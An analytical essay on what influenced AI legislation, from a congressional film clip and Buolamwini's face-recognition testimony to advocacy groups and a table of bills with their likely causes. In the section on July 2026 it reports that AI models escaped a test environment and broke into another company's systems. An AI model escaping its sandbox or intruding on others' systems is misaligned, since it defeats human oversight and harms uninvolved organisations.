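Representative Krishnamoorthi showed a film clip of a rogue AI army to a House committee in June 2025. In *You should update on how DC is talking about AI* (Abby Babby, 2025), a forum post written two days later, Babby told colleagues to watch the whole hearing and said Krishnamoorthi had described the clip as "misaligned AGI fighting humanity".

In the official transcript from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Krishnamoorthi uses the vocabulary of a film to describe an army that has broken loose from human control. He never calls the army "misaligned". That word was Babby's, and a reader of the post would wrongly think that Krishnamoorthi had used the researchers' vocabulary.

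He announced at the same hearing that he was working on an AGI Safety Act, but the film does little to explain why. He could have seen *The Matrix* long before, and it contains no proposal to align AI with human values. He had also met Anthropic's Jack Clark before the hearing. He probably chose the clip because colleagues would recognise it. The clip helped him explain a danger he had learned about elsewhere, and it may have influenced the members watching more than it influenced him.

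### Buolamwini and face recognition

Joy Buolamwini's research is the strongest case of work on AI ethics shaping what legislators proposed. She and Timnit Gebru presented their study of error rates in facial analysis software in February 2018. On May 22, 2019, she testified to the House Oversight Committee and asked for a moratorium on police use of face recognition. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez questioned her about the findings, including which groups the software worked best and worst for. Jim Jordan, the committee's senior Republican, was more concerned about government surveillance, but he also thought it was time for a pause.

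This record shows that legislators had encountered the research, understood its main result and discussed her remedy. On June 25, 2020, Democrats in both chambers introduced a bill to stop federal agencies from using face recognition until Congress passed a law to permit it. The bill went further than she had asked in some respects but shared her basic idea of a moratorium. Congress did not pass it.

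Her popular works came too late to explain the hearing. *Coded Bias*, a documentary in which she is the central figure, premiered in January 2020 and reached Netflix in 2021. *Unmasking AI* appeared in October 2023. The film could have helped the 2020 bill, though few people outside festival audiences had seen it by then. Technical research and witness testimony came first, and the film and book then brought the story to a wider public. A legislator who mentions *Unmasking AI* today may be citing findings that reached Congress four years before the book was published.

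Other people were also pressing Congress on face recognition. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's software, which wrongly matched 28 of them with people who had been arrested. San Francisco banned its own agencies from using face recognition eight days before Buolamwini testified. In December 2019 NIST published its own tests, which found that many programs had higher rates of false matches for some racial groups. On June 24, 2020, the day before the moratorium bill was introduced and during a month of protests over the police killing of George Floyd, the *New York Times* reported the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams.

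No sponsor could have written a bill overnight in response to the article about Williams. The research and testimony better explain the remedy, while the protests and the arrest better explain why the sponsors acted that week. Buolamwini therefore probably influenced the bill, but so did other people and events. Her influence also depended on a simple demonstration, because a legislator can immediately understand that software fails more often on dark-skinned women. Researchers who worry about loss of control had nothing comparable to show until AI systems began to misbehave outside the laboratory.

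### The July 2026 incident

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems, as MeriTalk reported. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed three smaller incidents of its own. Many politicians have since cited these events, so they are the most obvious alternative to books and television as an explanation for the bills that followed.

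The draft of the AI Kill Switch Act is stamped July 13, which suggests that its sponsors had begun writing it for a reason other than the OpenAI incident. House lawmakers introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, and news reports presented it as a response. Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026) has a typical headline. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, quotes Lieu as saying that the incident showed the need for mandatory safeguards.

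Lieu cited two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and said their hacking abilities were so advanced that the Commerce Department had used export controls to restrict access to them. He has a computer science degree from Stanford, so he had some of the background needed to follow the technical argument without a popular guide.

*What Washington Says About AGI* can be used to check who was worried before July. Its author had one language model search for every member's public statements on AI and another score them on measures including concern about human extinction. The search found no substantial quotations from 151 members. About 20 members took artificial general intelligence seriously, including Lieu, Moran, Hawley, Blumenthal, Sanders, Sherman and Krishnamoorthi. Some of the others cared only about beating China.

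The scores are noisy, as the author admits, and one commenter pointed out that politicians can say they are worried and still vote against every bill on the subject. But the list is useful because it dates from six months before the incident. The sponsors of the Kill Switch Act, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and Sherman's bill were all on it, so the incident cannot have been what first persuaded them.

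Lieu, Bill Foster and Don Beyer, three of the members most concerned about AI safety, all had technical training. Foster, a physicist, programmed neural networks in the 1990s, and Beyer was taking a master's degree in machine learning at the age of 75. Their concern may have come from their education rather than from a book or programme. But three people are too few to establish a pattern, and a member might enrol in a course because a book had already alarmed him.

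The incident is a more plausible explanation for the involvement of Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat behind the House version of the superintelligence ban. He was not on the January list. On August 10 he and Delia Ramirez of Illinois led 19 members in a letter asking the Speaker of the House for hearings with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to MeriTalk, they asked what failures "or potential negligence at the companies" had caused the incidents, and warned that AI could displace millions of workers. Six weeks later he and Sanders unveiled their bill. The incident seems to have drawn Casar's attention to loss of control over AI, but he approached it as a question about how companies behave.

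Sanders had started earlier, with a bill in March 2026 to stop the construction of data centres. In August he called on OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause development because they were "losing control". The headline of Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) connects the ban to the incident. That connection is probably right about the timing and about Casar, but it is less convincing as an account of what Sanders believed.

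### Advocates who write, brief and testify

In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI wrote a bill before it had a sponsor. It invited any parliamentarian who wanted to "table our bill" to get in touch. In an endorsement on the same page, the actor Stephen Fry asked members to introduce "ControlAI's Bill" as a private member's bill, which a member can propose without the government. Alex Sobel presented it in September 2026. ControlAI also advised on the separate amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency.

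Advocacy therefore explains the wording and remedy of Sobel's bill better than any book does, but it explains less about why he took it up. A briefing may have convinced him, or he may already have been worried and glad to find a text ready. Dated statements he made before he met the campaigners would help show which.

The link between advocates and the AI Kill Switch Act is looser. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network testified in June 2025 to the committee on which Moran sits. In his written statement, Beall (2025) warned of "an existential crisis" if any nation developed superintelligence under present conditions, and told members that the builders of these systems were buying remote bunkers. Rep. Min's office also names him in its account of the April 2026 House roundtable. Three months later, Beall praised the Act, which Moran had co-sponsored, saying "Brakes are the reason cars go fast"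 in the article posted by Rep. Lieu's office, which also lists ControlAI and two other groups among the bill's supporters.

Moran had therefore heard Beall's case a year before he introduced the bill. But at that hearing he gave his own explanation of how AI systems write their own rules, so he had learned about the problem before Beall answered his question. Support from four advocacy groups on the day of a bill's introduction suggests its sponsors had consulted them, though groups often endorse bills they had no part in writing.

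Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, reported that Sanders planned a private briefing for senators on September 16. The speakers were to be Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the July break-in. They had an hour, and no AI company was on the programme. Sanders unveiled the superintelligence ban one week later, but the timing alone doesn't show that the briefing led to it.

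Sanders organised the briefing and had asked for a pause a month before it, so those two dates alone do not show that the briefing produced the bill. He was also already campaigning, and a photograph published by Roll Call shows him speaking at a conference on AI legislation on September 15. The briefing is more likely to have mattered to the senators he invited. Testing this would require comparing what they said about AI before September 16 with what they said afterwards, and with what absent senators said.

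Advocates and books partly overlap as explanations. Tegmark wrote *Life 3.0*, a popular 2017 book on advanced AI, and Soares advised Sherman after writing his own book. A book can persuade a campaigner, who then persuades a legislator who never reads it. The four tests would miss this influence because they depend on contact between the legislator and the book.

### Companies, their employees and funded staff

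The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act "responds directly to Pacing the Frontier", according to the office of its sponsor, Rep. Whitesides. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that would make it possible to slow automated AI research deliberately. The bill covers the same danger but provides only for monitoring it.

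A sponsor has an incentive to claim such support, because backing from 1,300 insiders makes a bill look well informed. The claim still fits the dates and the subject, and it suggests a source of loss-of-control ideas that has little to do with popular media. Executives were making the same case abroad. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported that, as Sanders presented his ban, technology chiefs were urging the United Nations to act.

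Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, gives a similar account of his education. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) writes that he has spent four years learning about AI "from experts, companies and researchers" and has been hearing about the threat to humanity for years. He isn't sure everyone in Congress has done the same. He mentions no book, film or programme, though he calls the loss of control over colluding AI agents "science fiction come to life". This omission is weak evidence that he had no popular sources, because politicians like to present themselves as students of experts. But many AI companies are in California, and he has had more opportunity than most senators to hear from them directly.

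Companies also lobby over the details, and their positions differ. OpenAI publicly opposed SB 1047, which included a shutdown requirement, while Anthropic endorsed the milder SB 53 three weeks before Governor Newsom signed it. Such lobbying can explain why a bill that defines the danger in strong terms offers only a weak remedy.

Outside money can also reach legislators through their staff. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, selected and placed them. Critics feared that the fellows would shift Congress's attention from present harms to extinction. The foundation and Horizon have said that the programme operates independently of its funders. That December,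 Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to pay for a different group of congressional AI fellows.

The fellows could have influenced bills on loss of control, because they arrived before such bills became common. A fellow who drafts a definition or recommends a book to a senator may leave no public trace. But a 2023 report on who paid for staff cannot show what those staff contributed to bills in 2025 and 2026, though drafts, emails or interviews with former fellows could.

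### What the dates allow

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* went on sale on September 16, 2025. It cannot explain SB 53, which California's legislature had passed three days earlier. It is also a poor explanation for the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which the senators introduced 13 days after publication. They could have seen an advance copy, but Blumenthal had already spoken in July 2023 about machines that resist being switched off.

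| Bill or law | Date | Explanation that fits best | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition moratorium (US) | Introduced June 25, 2020 | Buolamwini's research and testimony, then protests and a wrongful arrest | Several groups had similar findings |
| SB 53 (California) | Passed September 13, 2025 | The vetoed SB 1047 and the negotiations that followed | Original source of its sponsor's concern |
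| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (US) | Introduced September 29, 2025 | Hearings since 2023 | Who drafted the definitions |
| AI Research and Threat Assessment Act (US) | After September 2025 | Sherman's long-standing concern, with advice from Soares | How much Soares contributed |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Drafted by July 13, 2026 | Earlier concern and advocacy, with the July incident adding urgency | Whether the drafters knew of the incident early |
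| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act (US) | After the July 2026 statement | Appeal by AI company employees | Rests on the sponsor's own account |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Unveiled September 23, 2026 | Sanders's earlier campaign and the July incident | Role of outside advisers |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | Presented September 2026 | ControlAI's drafting and briefings | What Sobel believed beforehand |

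Only Sherman's bill has a documented connection to a popular book about AI, and he held the central belief before that book existed. The later bills came out after the book had been on sale for months, so it could in principle have influenced them. The table's explanations for those bills are stronger only because someone put them on record.
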